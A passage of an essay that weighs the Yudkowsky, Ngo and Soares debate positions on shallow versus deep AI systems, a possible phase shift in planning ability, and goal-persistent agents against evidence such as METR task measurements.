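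His forecast that shallow systems would neither save nor destroy the world hasn't failed either, but five years is weak support, since most views of AI implied the same result. It is also unclear whether the forecast still covers today's models. They may have deeper methods than GPT-3 had, or many more shallow patterns that combine well, and we can't tell which by counting the tasks they complete. Yudkowsky's suspicion about adding layers is hard to test for the same reason. Developers have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how far larger networks would have got by themselves.

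The evidence so far fits the idea of a phase shift least well. Models went from GPT-3's short answers to software tasks that take people many hours, and the measurements show no obvious point at which clumsy planning gave way to the laser-like kind. Ngo's continuous spectrum describes this period better. Soares could reply that the shift will come later, when AIs make plans that could change the course of history, and METR's tasks are too short to test this.

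There has hardly been a fair test of Ngo's hope for systems that understand the world much better than humans do but pursue goals in it much less. A commenter under RobertM's post observed that AI companies explicitly want systems that stay coherent over long periods, because those are the ones that can solve new problems. Agents that pursue goals persistently therefore exist partly because companies chose to build them, so their existence doesn't show that a company aiming for knowledge without persistence would have failed.
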